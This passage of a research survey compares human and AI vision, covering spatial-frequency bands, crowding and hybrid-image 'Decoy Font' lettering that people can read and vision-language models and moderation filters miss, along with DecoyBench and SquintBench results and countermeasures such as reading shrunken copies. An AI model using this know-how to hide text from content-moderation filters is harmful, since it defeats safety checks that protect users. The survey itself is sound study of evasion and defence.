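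The same multiplication explains why the band moves less than the letters do. Halving a letter's size shifts its information curve up by one octave in cycles per degree, but the eye's curve stays where it is, so the peak of the product moves only part of the way. How far it moves depends on how steeply each curve falls:

exponent = b² ÷ (a² + b²)

For small letters, a is 1.26 octaves, the half-width of the information curve on its low-frequency side, and b is 1.28 octaves, the half-width of the eye's curve on its high-frequency side. The exponent is 1.28² ÷ (1.26² + 1.28²) = 0.51, so halving the letter's size raises the peak frequency by a factor of about 1.4, not 2. For large letters, where the opposite sides of the curves matter, the exponent is 0.56.

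Chung and colleagues tested three people with single letters filtered into nine bands, both straight ahead and below the point where they were looking. The human exponents were between 0.56 and 0.63. For letters straight ahead, people's band averaged 2.36 octaves wide, compared with 2.25 in a simulation of the model. But people's best frequency for these letters was 27% higher than the model's, a gap too large to be explained by errors in measuring contrast sensitivity. The researchers speculate that people mentally fill in edges that the filtering removed, but leave the cause open.

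The two accounts make different predictions when an experimenter changes what the eye can see. In *Letter identification*, Oruc and Landy added white noise that made people about equally sensitive to all frequencies. If uneven sensitivity alone moves the band, the noise should remove the effect of letter size. It did so in their ideal observer, but the effect remained in people. Oruc and Landy suggest that people have adapted over the long term to their eyes' normal sensitivity and keep reading the same way when conditions change.

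The other test is whether people can avoid noise by switching to a different band. If their channel is fixed, they can't, and the threshold increases caused by low-frequency and high-frequency noise should add up to the increase caused by noise at all frequencies. The sum will be smaller if people can switch, because each half alone will then raise the threshold less. Majaj and colleagues found no switching. Neither did Oruc, Landy and Pelli with letters made of fine stripes, where a model that decoded the stripes and matched templates used a completely different part of the spectrum from people. This difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that the picture alone determines which band people use. But Oruc and Landy found switching with stronger noise, and they argue that the noise used by Majaj and colleagues was too weak to make switching worthwhile.

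Both accounts are therefore wrong in their simplest versions. Uneven sensitivity probably explains the form of the band, but people don't recalculate the best band for every picture, and they aren't limited to one band either. They may still read text when strong noise covers their usual band, as long as other frequencies are fairly clean, so a filter that assumes a fixed band can underestimate what people can read.

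### Fourteen people and 76 networks

The main comparison with machines used photographs, not letters. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues took 1,100 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. They turned the pictures grey, reduced their contrast to 20%, and added noise at one of four strengths in one of seven bands. Each band was an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Including one without noise, there were 29 conditions. Fourteen people recruited online chose one of 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck, for each picture, with no time limit. The researchers gave the same task to 76 networks, including conventional image classifiers, vision transformers, and networks trained to resist attacks.

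The threshold here is the amount of noise that lowers accuracy to 50%, so a low threshold in a band means the observer depends on that band. The human band was 1.00 octave wide. Network bands ranged from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves, and Subramanian and colleagues describe them as two to four times as wide as the human band.

The supplement to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* lists the fitted curves. The human curve is centred near 40 cycles per image and runs from 28 to 56. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, has almost the same centre, but its band is four octaves wide, running from about 10 cycles per image up to the finest detail that a picture 224 pixels wide can hold. Noise in the outer parts of that range lowers the network's accuracy and hardly affects people. The experiment measured this directly for these classifiers and photographs, but it is still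 a prediction for lettering.

Applying it to lettering also requires a conversion, because frequency per image and frequency per letter are different things:

cycles per image = cycles per letter × number of letters that fit across the image

People usually identify letters using a band at 3 cycles per letter, which is 39 cycles per image when the image is 13 letters wide. At 40 letters wide, the band would be at 120 cycles per image, more than a 224-pixel input can carry. The network then fails because the detail is missing, regardless of how wide its own band is.

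The exact ratio is uncertain. When the curve is fitted to each person separately, the supplement gives a human width of 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54, which makes the network bands about 1.6 to 4.2 times as wide. The measurement was also coarse. The noise bands were an octave apart, which is as wide as the human band, and the test used so few noise strengths that many different networks had identical curves. The paper names ViT-B, a vision transformer, as the network with the narrowest band, but the supplement's numbers imply 3.5 octaves for ViT-B and 2.3 for an EfficientNet trained with Noisy Student. The classifiers do seem to have had wider bands than people in this test, but "two to four times" should not be treated as a constant.

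### Shape, texture and resistance to attack

Subramanian and colleagues also looked at whether the width of the band explains other differences between people and networks, including shape bias, the tendency to recognize things by shape rather than surface texture. Robert Geirhos and colleagues measured shape bias with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People chose the shape 99% of the time. Most of the 76 networks chose it 10% to 20% of the time, though vision transformers and some very large classifiers did better. Shape bias matters for reading text because a letter is the same letter whatever texture fills it.

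Networks with narrower bands had more shape bias. Each extra octave of width went with a drop of about 22 percentage points in shape bias, and width alone explained 29% of the variation between networks. Adding two other measurements from the noise test, the band's centre and the network's peak sensitivity to noise, raised this to 51%. This is a correlation, and the researchers say that more experiments would be needed to show a cause.

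The results on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to tiny changes calculated to fool a network, are harder to interpret. Among ten versions of ResNet-50 trained with increasing amounts of adversarial examples, the more resistant versions had wider, less human bands and did worse on ordinary photos. The three properties of the band explained 66% of the differences in resistance among these networks. When the researchers repeated the test with a weaker and more common attack, the link between resistance and width disappeared for this group. They think the attack was too weak to separate the networks, since even a little adversarial training was enough to withstand it.

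Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that developers look for ways to narrow the band. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge*, a poster at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting. They trained networks to favour either low frequencies or the human band, by filtering the training images or adding noise to the other bands. Neither preference made the networks more resistant to adversarial attacks. Networks trained to match activity in the human visual system did become more resistant, and they also came to rely more on the human band. The human band therefore seems to be a by-product of something else that makes human vision robust.

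In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) measured shape bias, the critical band, and preferences for low or high frequencies in 48 models. No single bias tracked performance across all four kinds of test they used: ordinary images, damaged images, changes such as artistic renditions, and adversarial attacks. The width of a filter's band, or its shape bias, is therefore a poor general measure of how well the filter will cope with unusual text, though the band can help predict which noise will hurt it.

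### Is a wide band a fault?

The networks' wide bands may be an advantage, because useful information extends well beyond the human band. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026), in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers*, tested 18 networks and five ideal observers on ImageNet pictures in filtered noise, this time with all 1,000 categories. The ideal observers relied most on the lowest frequencies and progressively less on higher ones, much as Solomon and Pelli's had with letters. The networks still used the available information very poorly, with an efficiency of about 0.00007, which means that an ideal observer could do equally well with roughly 1/14,000 of the signal energy.

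The same poster reports an average network band about two octaves wide. Peiris and colleagues call this consistent with earlier work, but the band is narrower than that of any of the 76 networks in the 2023 study. *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports a human band about 1.5 octaves wide for photographs. The difference between the network average and this human band is small, though the comparison is loose because the studies used different tasks.

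Yancy and colleagues showed seven people photographs at 3, 6 and 12 degrees of visual angle, for a fifth of a second each. The centre of the human band followed the same 2/3-power rule as it does for letters. Going from 3 to 12 degrees should therefore raise the centre by a factor of about 1.6 in cycles per image, or two-thirds of an octave, which is a considerable shift for a band only 1.5 octaves wide. Noise that doesn't stop people from recognising a thumbnail may interfere when the same picture fills the screen, and vice versa. Since the network's input doesn't change with viewing size, a human-only zone defined by noise applies only to a particular range of viewing sizes.

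### Current models and text

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run critical-band masking on a modern VLM or its vision encoder. The 76 networks in the 2023 study were classifiers that took 224-pixel inputs by default. They are more like the simple filters that score a whole image than like the models that now transcribe text.

The closest work on VLMs tests whether they can detect faint patterns. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* compares models with people, who are most sensitive to patterns of about 4 to 6 cycles per degree and less sensitive to lower and higher frequencies. Some of the models have a similar peak, while others have sensitivity curves that are flat, only rise or only fall. The models were mainly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones. These results don't establish which frequencies VLMs use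 to read, because detecting a pattern is a much simpler task than naming a letter. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) compares 45 vision models with people on nine types of test, including masking one pattern with another, but these tests also use simple patterns and noise rather than letters.

In tests on noisy letters, networks have outperformed people. *Identification of letters distorted by physiologically-inspired spatial scrambling* (Zhu and Baldwin, 2026) used four lowercase letters that contained only detail around 3 cycles per letter, covered with band-limited noise. Eighteen people, not counting two excluded as outliers, tolerated about half as much noise as the average network and 29% as much as the best one. The researchers had trained these networks on the task, and twenty networks built specially for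 it did about as well as an ideal observer. Networks trained on a different distortion of the same letters did worse in noise, so the advantage depended on the training. The study doesn't settle whether networks use wider bands than people do for letters, because it varied the strength of the noise but not its frequency band.

A wide band also doesn't imply that a network can read from any part of it. The six VLMs tested in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* received the low frequencies that carried the shaded phrases and still failed to read the phrases. Critical-band masking measures which frequencies a model needs free of noise when all frequencies show the same thing. It remains unproven that current VLMs have wider bands than people, or that any network does for text. To test this directly, researchers could show people and VLMs the same lettering in the same noise bands, at several letter sizes,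 and fit both sets of thresholds in the same way.

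## Crowding: how neighbouring letters interfere

A letter that is easy to read by itself may become unreadable when other letters are close to it. Vision scientists call this crowding, and it is strongest away from where the eyes are looking. Someone who keeps looking at the first word of a line can see print further along but can't read it, even though they might easily name a single letter of the same size in the same place.

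*The uncrowded window of object recognition* (Pelli and Tillman, 2008) describes recognition as two steps. The visual system first detects simple features, such as the strokes of a letter, and then combines them into an object. Away from the point of gaze, it combines features over too large an area, so strokes from several letters get jumbled together. Crowding seems to leave the first step intact, because people who look at a crowded pattern and can't report its tilt still show most or all of the usual after-effect of that tilt.

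### Crowding, eyesight and masking

Covering a letter's neighbours shows whether crowding, rather than blur or poor eyesight, is making it hard to read. If the letter becomes readable, the eye was already receiving enough detail. Ordinary masking, in which a pattern overlaps the letter, can make the letter disappear, but crowding never does. Overlap masking also works over the same distance everywhere in the visual field, while crowding acts over a greater distance as the letter moves away from the point of gaze. The overlapping English words in *Visible Yet Unreadable* are closer to masking than to crowding.

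Pelli, Waugh and colleagues (2016), in *A clinical test for visual crowding*, give separate formulas for the size limit and the spacing limit, based on earlier measurements away from the point of gaze:

smallest letter = 0.029 × (distance from gaze + 2.72)

smallest spacing = 0.3 × (distance from gaze + 0.45)

Everything is in degrees of visual angle, and spacing runs from the centre of one letter to the centre of the next.

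| Distance from gaze | Smallest letter | Smallest spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.08° | 0.14° |
| 1° | 0.11° | 0.44° |
| 5° | 0.22° | 1.6° |
| 10° | 0.37° | 3.1° |

Ten degrees from the point of gaze, letters in a row are readable only if the spacing between them is more than eight times the width of the smallest readable letter. At the point of gaze, the minimum spacing is close to the minimum letter width, and the formula overstates the spacing. Pelli and colleagues designed very thin digits to measure the minimum spacing there directly and got about 0.05 degrees.

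They also show how a reading chart can test whether letter size or spacing limits a reader. Each row has the same spacing throughout, but the characters on the left half are 1.5 times as large as those on the right. A reader limited by letter size can read further down the left half, while a reader limited by spacing gets equally far on both.

### The Bouma law

Herman Bouma reported in 1970 that neighbours interfere with a small letter if they are closer to it than about half its distance from the point of gaze. Pelli and Tillman generalized this observation to all objects and named it the Bouma law:

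critical spacing = b × distance from gaze

Critical spacing is the smallest distance between objects at which crowding stops. It is proportional to the distance from the point of gaze, and the ratio between them, the Bouma factor b, is roughly 0.5. If letters are 0.5 degrees apart, the critical spacing matches the letter spacing at 1 degree from the point of gaze, so people can read five letters at a glance, the one they are looking at and two on each side.

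The law also works with distances on a screen. Letters 3 centimetres from the point of gaze need to be about 1.5 centimetres apart. Leaning in increases the visual angle between letters and their angle from the point of gaze in the same proportion, so viewing distance makes little difference to crowding at the edge of vision, as *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* points out. Leaning in does still help with small print.

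In the largest laboratory test of the law with eye tracking, Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, flashed three characters for 0.15 seconds and asked people to name the middle one. An eye tracker confirmed that they were looking at a central cross whenever the characters appeared to one side. The best simple fit was a straight line that doesn't quite reach zero at the point of gaze:

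critical spacing = b × (distance from gaze + offset)

The offset was about a quarter of a degree. This formula explained 82% of the variation across people and positions. After adjusting for differences in method, Kurzawski and colleagues estimated the Bouma factor at 0.24 to the right of gaze and 0.31 to the left, and at 0.35 from Bouma's own data. With the first two factors, letters 0.5 degrees apart stay legible out to about 1.8 degrees on the right and 1.4 on the left. That range holds six letters, one more than the rule of thumb gives.

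### What the law looks like in the brain

The primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, contains a map of the visual field in which the centre takes up most of the room. Position on this map grows with the logarithm of distance from gaze. A neighbour at the critical spacing, on the side away from the point of gaze, is 1 + b times as far out as the letter itself, so the two are separated on the cortex by

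separation = ln(1 + b) ÷ a

where a describes how quickly the map compresses, about 0.0577 per millimetre. Pelli and Tillman use b = 0.4, which gives 0.336 ÷ 0.0577 = 5.8, or about 6 millimetres. The letter's own position has dropped out of the formula, so the distance is the same across the map. This holds for neighbours on a line running outwards from the point of gaze, and the figure depends heavily on b. With 0.24, it would be 3.7 millimetres.

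The same arithmetic gives a constant distance in any area with a logarithmic map, so it doesn't establish that crowding happens in this one. To find the responsible area, Kurzawski, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Human V4 size predicts crowding distance*, calculated how many letters each of 49 people could fit into their visual field without crowding, and measured the size of four visual areas in each person's brain. The number of letters correlated with the size of V4, an area involved in recognizing objects (r = 0.65), but not with the size of the primary visual cortex or the two areas between it and V4. Letters had to be about 1.4 millimetres apart on the V4 map to avoid crowding.

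### Exceptions

In Pelli and Tillman's strict version of the law, a person's critical spacing depends only on the object's position and the direction of its neighbour. When a letter is to the left or right of the point of gaze, neighbours in the same line interfere from about twice as far away as neighbours directly above or below it. People also need more space between letters above the point of gaze than between letters the same distance below it.

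Other findings fit the strict version less well. On a grey background, white letters crowd a black letter much less than black letters do, or not at all. Pelli and Tillman tentatively suggest that dissimilar neighbours interfere over the same distance but more weakly. Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, gives more weight to grouping. Adding a background that seems to belong with the neighbours can remove the interference or reverse it. Results from three isolated letters therefore may not hold in a busy picture.

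Strasburger also notes that the Bouma factor usually varies between 0.3 and 0.7 from task to task, and argues that the law is the straight-line growth, not the figure of one half. The growth is only approximately linear, however. In Kurzawski and colleagues' data, the factor was 1.4 times as high at 10 degrees from gaze as at 5.

### The uncrowded window and reading speed

The letters around the point of gaze that are far enough apart to escape crowding form what Pelli and Tillman call the uncrowded window. Rearranging the straight-line formula gives its size:

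letters on each side = 1 ÷ b − offset ÷ letter spacing

With b at 0.24 and an offset of 0.25 degrees, this comes to 3.9 letters at a spacing of 1 degree, 3.7 at 0.5 degrees and only 1.7 at 0.1 degrees. The window hardly changes for ordinary print but shrinks quickly for tiny print. Reading speed follows the same pattern.

In 1985, Legge, Pelli and colleagues blamed the slow reading of small print on the limits of eyesight. Pelli and Tillman now call that a mistake. Their evidence is a comparison of widely and normally spaced text at several viewing distances, in which reading speed dropped at the same letter spacing regardless of letter size. Two other studies from 2007, cited by Chiu and Drieghe, measured crowding and eyesight separately and found that only crowding accounted for the link with reading speed. But spacing letters more widely than in normal text slows reading, as Yu, Cheung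 and colleagues note in *Effect of letter spacing on visual span and reading speed* (2007). The formula at least explains why the extra space doesn't help, since it brings hardly any more letters into the window.

Pelli and Tillman predict reading speed by assuming that the eyes make four stops a second and take in one window at each:

letters per second = 4 × letters in the window

A window of six letters gives 24 letters a second, or 240 words a minute at six characters per word, including the space. The rule fits data from normal readers from age six to adulthood fairly well without any adjustment. Most of the readers with dyslexia had smaller windows than others of their age, but they read at less than half the speed the rule predicts for their windows, so something else was also slowing them.

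Legge, Cheung and colleagues (2007), in *The case for the visual span as a sensory bottleneck in reading*, found a steeper relationship. One more letter in view went with 39% faster reading, while the four-stops rule predicts 20% for a change from five letters to six. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their readers saw words flashed one after another in the same place, which removes most of the need for eye movements.

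Newer results support a link between crowding and reading but complicate it. Bruns, Majaj and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding explains reading speed and comfort*, tested 24 fonts, each with 26 to 49 people. Differences in crowding explained 55% of the variation in ordinary reading speed, 54% in reading speed for flashed words, and 73% in how comfortable people found the text. The worst fonts had connected, broken or compressed letters. Such fonts may be hard to read for other reasons too, so these percentages don't measure how much of the slowness crowding causes.

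Critical spacing varied fourteenfold between fonts and sevenfold between people. The variation between fonts is hard to reconcile with the claim that critical spacing doesn't depend on the object. Font and reader together predicted 27% of the variation in individual reading speeds.

Bruns and colleagues report that people with more crowding read more slowly. Hu, Bruns and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences in crowding predict reading speed in rapid serial visual presentation*, confirmed this in 168 people for flashed words, with a moderate correlation (magnitude 0.38), but found no correlation for an ordinary short story. They speculate that other factors limit adults' reading speed on such a text more than crowding does.

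### Crowding in older networks

The main studies of crowding in image classifiers are from before the current generation of models. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small networks to recognize single handwritten digits and then added other characters beside the digits. Accuracy fell as neighbours were added or moved closer. The effect was worse when early layers merged signals from neighbouring parts of the picture, which resembles the explanation of human crowding. But the software shrank the pictures so much that digits were less than 4 pixels wide when they reached the standard networks, so it is hard to separate the effect of crowding from lack of detail.

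Training on cluttered pictures helped only with similar clutter. Networks trained on digits with neighbours 120 pixels away in the original picture did better with such neighbours than without any. When the neighbours were 240 pixels away, the networks did worse than on isolated digits. People do better when neighbours are farther away, so these networks had probably learned a particular arrangement rather than how to separate digits from clutter.

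Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, used larger networks and a design closer to human experiments:

1. They trained three types of network, a small one similar to the early classifier AlexNet, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, on eight letters (A, B, C, E, G, M, Q and Y) and two kinds of scenery. Each letter appeared alone, 56 pixels from the centre of a 224-pixel picture.
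2. They added one or two neighbouring letters, 25 to 45 pixels from the target in steps of 2 pixels, at many angles around it.
3. They varied the size of the letters and whether each was nearly black or nearly white. Most tests also blurred the picture towards its edges to imitate human sight.

If the centre of the picture stands for the point of gaze, the Bouma law predicts that crowding stops at a spacing of about 29 pixels. In most tests, it continued beyond that distance. The small network identified 97% of isolated letters but at most 35% of letters with one neighbour. Extrapolating from its results suggests that the neighbour would have to be 218 pixels away, nearly the width of the picture, to have no effect on accuracy. DenseNet-121 was affected much less by one neighbour, but with two, its accuracy had still not fully recovered at a spacing of 45 pixels.

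The networks also lacked several features of human crowding. Letter size makes little difference to crowding in people, but most of the networks did better with smaller letters and some did better with larger ones. Giving the neighbours a different shade helps people but didn't reliably help the networks. In people, the neighbour further from the point of gaze interferes more, while in the networks the one nearer the centre did. People often report a neighbour by mistake, but the networks almost never did so more often than chance would predict. As in people, though, neighbours on a line through the centre interfered more than those at right angles to it.

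None of these networks had seen the letters with neighbours during training, whereas people have years of practice with text. The results are a warning about classifiers trained on isolated objects, but only weak evidence about VLMs that can read whole pages.

### Letter spacing in current models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied letter spacing in steps to find a VLM's critical spacing. The closest work measures other things. *BYO-Eval* (2025) includes a test in which models identify objects that are spread out instead of densely packed, and reports that accuracy still depended heavily on how explicit the prompt was. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) uses tasks in which neighbouring items suggest a different answer from the target, so it tests how models handle conflicting content rather than how much space they need around a letter.

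VLMs could have a spacing limit too. One visual token in most Gemma 4 models covers 48 by 48 pixels, enough for several small letters, and letters might be harder to separate when more of them share a token. Vohra and Xu's letter charts can't test this, because shrinking a code reduces letter size and spacing together. A chart like the one by Pelli and colleagues, with two letter sizes at the same spacing, could distinguish a size limit from a spacing limit in models as well as in people.

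### A glance and a closer look

Crowding makes text harder for people to read, so it normally shrinks the human-only zone. If a model can't read a certain kind of soft, shaded lettering at any spacing, that lettering is in the zone only when the letters are far enough apart for people to read. With clear print, tight spacing may favour the model. A VLM has no point of gaze and receives every part of the picture at the same resolution, so it might read a dense line in the corner that a person glancing at the middle would miss. Spacing could create a human-only zone only if a model needed more space between letters than people do, as the small network did in 2019.

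A person who has time can escape most crowding by moving their eyes. Pelli and Tillman point out that concentrating on a crowded letter doesn't make it readable, but moving the gaze nearer to it does. At the point of gaze, the crowding limit of 0.05 degrees is only about 2 pixels on the monitor described earlier, viewed from 60 centimetres. Letters that close together are also near the limit of eyesight, so leaning closer to the screen does help.

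Eye movements can distort laboratory results. Kurzawski and colleagues measured an average Bouma factor of 0.20 at 5 degrees to the left and right when they tracked people's gaze, but 0.12 when they didn't. They think some people were peeking at the places where letters might appear.

Someone scrolling through a feed has much less time. At four stops a second and six letters per stop, they can read about 12 letters in half a second. That is enough for HAPPY HUMAN but not for a sentence, and only if their eyes land on the lettering. With letters 0.5 degrees apart and a Bouma factor of one half, a person can read a letter only when looking within about 1 degree of it. That area covers about 3% of a picture 10 degrees wide and high, which is about as wide as a phone held at 40 centimetres. People don't look at random places, so the chance of looking close enough could be much higher or lower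 than 3%. Scrolling doesn't increase the critical spacing as long as the letters move together, though it may blur them.

A human-only zone therefore needs a stated viewing time. Brief exposures would give a better estimate of how many people read the words as they scroll past than the untimed test by İncidelen and colleagues. For a safety filter, though, unlimited time is the safer standard, because anyone who notices lettering in a feed can stop and read it.

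## Two messages at different scales in one image

A hybrid image combines one picture in fine detail with another in broad shading, so what people see depends on how far away they are. *Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) shows faces that look sad from close up and happy or surprised from a few metres away. The picture of SORRY ROBOT and HAPPY HUMAN is a hybrid image made of words. Such pictures help to settle whether a model misses coarse lettering because it cannot recognize the letters at all or because finer detail interferes.

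### Why stepping back changes what people see

As with single letters, moving away from a picture raises its cycles per degree:

cycles per degree = cycles per image ÷ width of the picture in degrees

Suppose a picture 10 centimetres wide contains a coarse pattern with 10 cycles across and a fine one with 100. From 57 centimetres away, the picture is 10 degrees wide, so the patterns have 1 and 10 cycles per degree, and both are visible. From four times that distance, the picture is 2.5 degrees wide, so the patterns have 4 and 40 cycles per degree. The coarse pattern becomes clearer because it is now in the range people are most sensitive to, while the fine one fades because it is close to the limit of normal eyesight.

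Shrinking the picture on the screen has the same effect. Squinting or taking off one's glasses can also blur away the fine detail. In *Decoy Font*, a Hacker News discussion started by ray__, one person saw SORRY ROBOT with reading glasses on and HAPPY HUMAN with them off.

What people see also depends on viewing time and task. Oliva and Schyns had earlier found that people who saw a hybrid scene for 30 milliseconds named the coarse picture, while people who saw it for 150 milliseconds named the fine one first. When hybrid faces were shown for 50 milliseconds, people judging emotion relied on the coarse face, but people judging gender used either face about equally often. Neither group noticed that there were two faces. According to Oliva and colleagues, it is almost impossible to switch between the layers of a well-made hybrid image at will from a fixed distance. People often see only one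 layer at a time, but they can see the other by moving closer or farther away.

### The Decoy Font and DecoyBench

Eric Lu, founder of the font company Mixfont, released a typeface based on this effect in July 2026. Dezeen's *Decoy Font protects messages from being read by AI* describes his tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5, in which both models read a picture of the words "sleep early" as "binge shows". Lu told the magazine that models might read the font easily within a few months.

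İncidelen and colleagues used the font to make DecoyBench, the set of 300 pictures described at the start. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.6 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. The table gives the percentage of phrases that people and models got completely right. The model figures are ranges over all six models and both prompts.

| Picture size | Outlined, people | Outlined, models | Shaded, people | Shaded, models |
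|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 99.7 | 80.3–99.7 | 96.3 | 0–1.0 |
| 64 × 64 | 0 | 0 | 98.7 | 93.7–100 |

The prompt that described the shading also told the models to read as if the image were blurred, but it mainly affected how many phrases they reported. Gemini 3.6 Flash reported an average of 1.9 phrases per picture, up from 1.0, but got the shaded phrase right in only 0.7% of pictures. The Claude models nearly always reported just one phrase. The models couldn't switch layers on request, just as people can't from a fixed distance, and the models had no way to step back.

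The figures for human readers come from a small study of ten participants, in which only two people read each picture and all the pictures used one style of lettering. Participants saw pictures at both sizes, so some may have known a shaded phrase from the small copy before they saw the large one. The font also isn't equally easy for everyone to read. Several people in the Hacker News discussion could at first see only SORRY ROBOT.

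### Words hidden in scenes

An earlier paper, *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025), tested scenes instead of overlapping phrases. The light and dark areas of an AI-generated picture, such as a city street, formed a hidden word or object. Li, Cai and Wang showed 11 models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56 pictures with hidden text and 56 with hidden objects, a test set they call HC-Bench, and asked whether anything was hidden in each. No model scored above 5.36% on either kind. Even when a follow-up question named the right answer, the best score was 10.71%. When they shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, scores rose to between 91% and 100%.

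Other groups have found much smaller gains on the same pictures. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shrank 84 of them to five sizes and tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored at best 57.1% on text and 30.4% on objects. In *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the best of five models read 33.9% of the hidden texts after the pictures were shrunk.

Differences in models, questions and scoring could all contribute. Li and colleagues judged answers by hand and accepted a general category for an object, such as "face". They also asked the follow-up question that named the answer, and the paper does not make clear whether this raised the scores after shrinking. Their scores of 91% to 100% are therefore not a reliable estimate of how well a filter would do.

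HC-Bench is also hard for people. Peng and colleagues report that two readers who were allowed to squint read an average of only 35.7% of the texts. With a 90% cut-off for people, most of these pictures would fall outside any human-only zone. They are still useful evidence that shrinking images helps models, but they only weakly support the claim that people read hidden text better than models do.

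### Is fine detail the cause?

The models tested in DecoyBench can recognize the letters, because they read them from the small copy, which contains nothing that wasn't in the original. The failure must therefore arise in how the models process the larger picture. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that the models may prioritize the sharp outlines.

An experiment with objects supports this. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose the best description, from a list, of hybrid images that each combined two different objects. When people named one of the two objects, they named the coarse one 79.5% of the time. None of the open models tested exceeded 61.0%, though prompts optimized to bring out the coarse object raised InternVL3.5-8B to 67.5% and Qwen3.5-9B to 63.1%.

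The researchers then trained 32 extra tokens and added them to the image patches, leaving the models unchanged. With these tokens, both models named the coarse object about 99% of the time, including objects that had not appeared in the training pictures, so they must already have been able to recognize coarse objects. Without the tokens, InternVL3.5 and most of the Qwen3.5 models chose the coarse object slightly more often than the fine detail, so the near-total failure on DecoyBench may be specific to text.

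DecoyBench can't establish that the outlines cause the failures, because İncidelen and colleagues didn't test the two layers separately. Shrinking the image removes the outlines, but it also spreads each shaded letter over fewer patches. If models also failed on the shaded letters alone at 512 pixels, the outlines could not fully explain the failures.

Peng and colleagues come closer to separating these causes. Their test set, SquintBench, has 1,076 pictures from a content-moderation service, mostly profile photos with text in their coarse structure. They score each transcript from 0 to 100, with partial credit. If the text is HAPPY HUMAN, the transcript HAPPY HUMAM would score 91 because 10 of the 11 characters are right, but a transcript that is less than half right scores 0. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B scored when Peng and colleagues blurred the pictures, reduced the number of visual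 tokens, or did both.

| | About 400 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No added blur | 26.4 | 29.2 |
| Added blur | 39.3 | 67.0 |

Reducing the tokens alone added 3 points, blurring alone added 13, and doing both added 41, though the combined test used a stronger blur. Fine detail is evidently a large part of the problem, but removing it from a full-size picture is not enough. Raising the contrast did not help at all. This fits *SemVink*, in which Li and colleagues tried and failed to imitate squinting by changing brightness and contrast.

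The trouble seems to start with the vision encoder failing to pass the hidden characters on clearly to the language model. Peng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder's internal signals and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored up to 0.98 at detecting that a picture contained hidden text, but only up to 0.72 at identifying which Chinese character it was and up to 0.61 for Latin letters. When the researchers retrained Qwen on such pictures, changing only the encoder raised its score to 71.1, while changing only the language model raised it to 29.3.

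### Stronger models, and models with tools

The six DecoyBench models were not the strongest of their families even in mid-2026, and SquintBench includes more capable ones. Six people scored 98.6 on SquintBench, and the models scored as follows:

| Model | Original picture | One-eighth scale | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
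| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |

Greater general ability didn't solve the problem. These scores don't measure how common such failures are, because the researchers built the set from cases that had caused trouble in practice.

The results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 don't fit well with the idea that these models can recognize the letters once the fine detail is removed. Shrinking the pictures barely changed their scores or made them worse. The small size of the shrunken pictures can't be the whole reason, because GPT-5.6 and the smaller Claude models read DecoyBench phrases from copies of 64 by 64 pixels. Script may matter, since nearly all the SquintBench pictures mix Chinese characters with Latin letters. On the original pictures, Claude Opus 5 scored 33 on the Latin letters and 14 on the Chinese characters.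 But GPT-6 Astra did poorly on both, and the study doesn't explain why. The idea has strong support for DecoyBench and for Qwen, but it is unproven for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

Some users have had more success with the Decoy Font. In the Hacker News discussion, one person found that GPT, Claude and Gemini all gave only the outlined phrase at first. When told there was a second text, GPT-5.6 read it, Gemini read part of it and Claude couldn't see it. Two others reported that GPT-5.6 Sol read HAPPY HUMAN. One of its replies also named the font, which was new at the time, so the model may have found the answer on the web or in the screenshot. These are single attempts, mostly on the font's own demonstration pictures, and chat services may let a model process the image before it answers. *GestaltBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o found the word "Faith" in a park scene after a prompt suggested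 squinting or viewing it from a distance.

A model that can crop and resize pictures could in principle shrink an image to get the effect a person gets by stepping back. One user in the discussion posted instructions that they said let an AI agent read the font easily. Peng and colleagues also mention VACoT, a method that trains a model to decide when to zoom in or out. But no published study appears to have tested a model with image tools on DecoyBench or SquintBench, or to have run either benchmark on the strongest models of December 2026. A model with these tools also may not use them if it has already read a sensible phrase.

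### Reading a smaller copy

A filter can avoid this problem by checking a smaller copy of every picture. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, and halving again leaves a sixteenth. A full set of halved copies, called an image pyramid, therefore adds

1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

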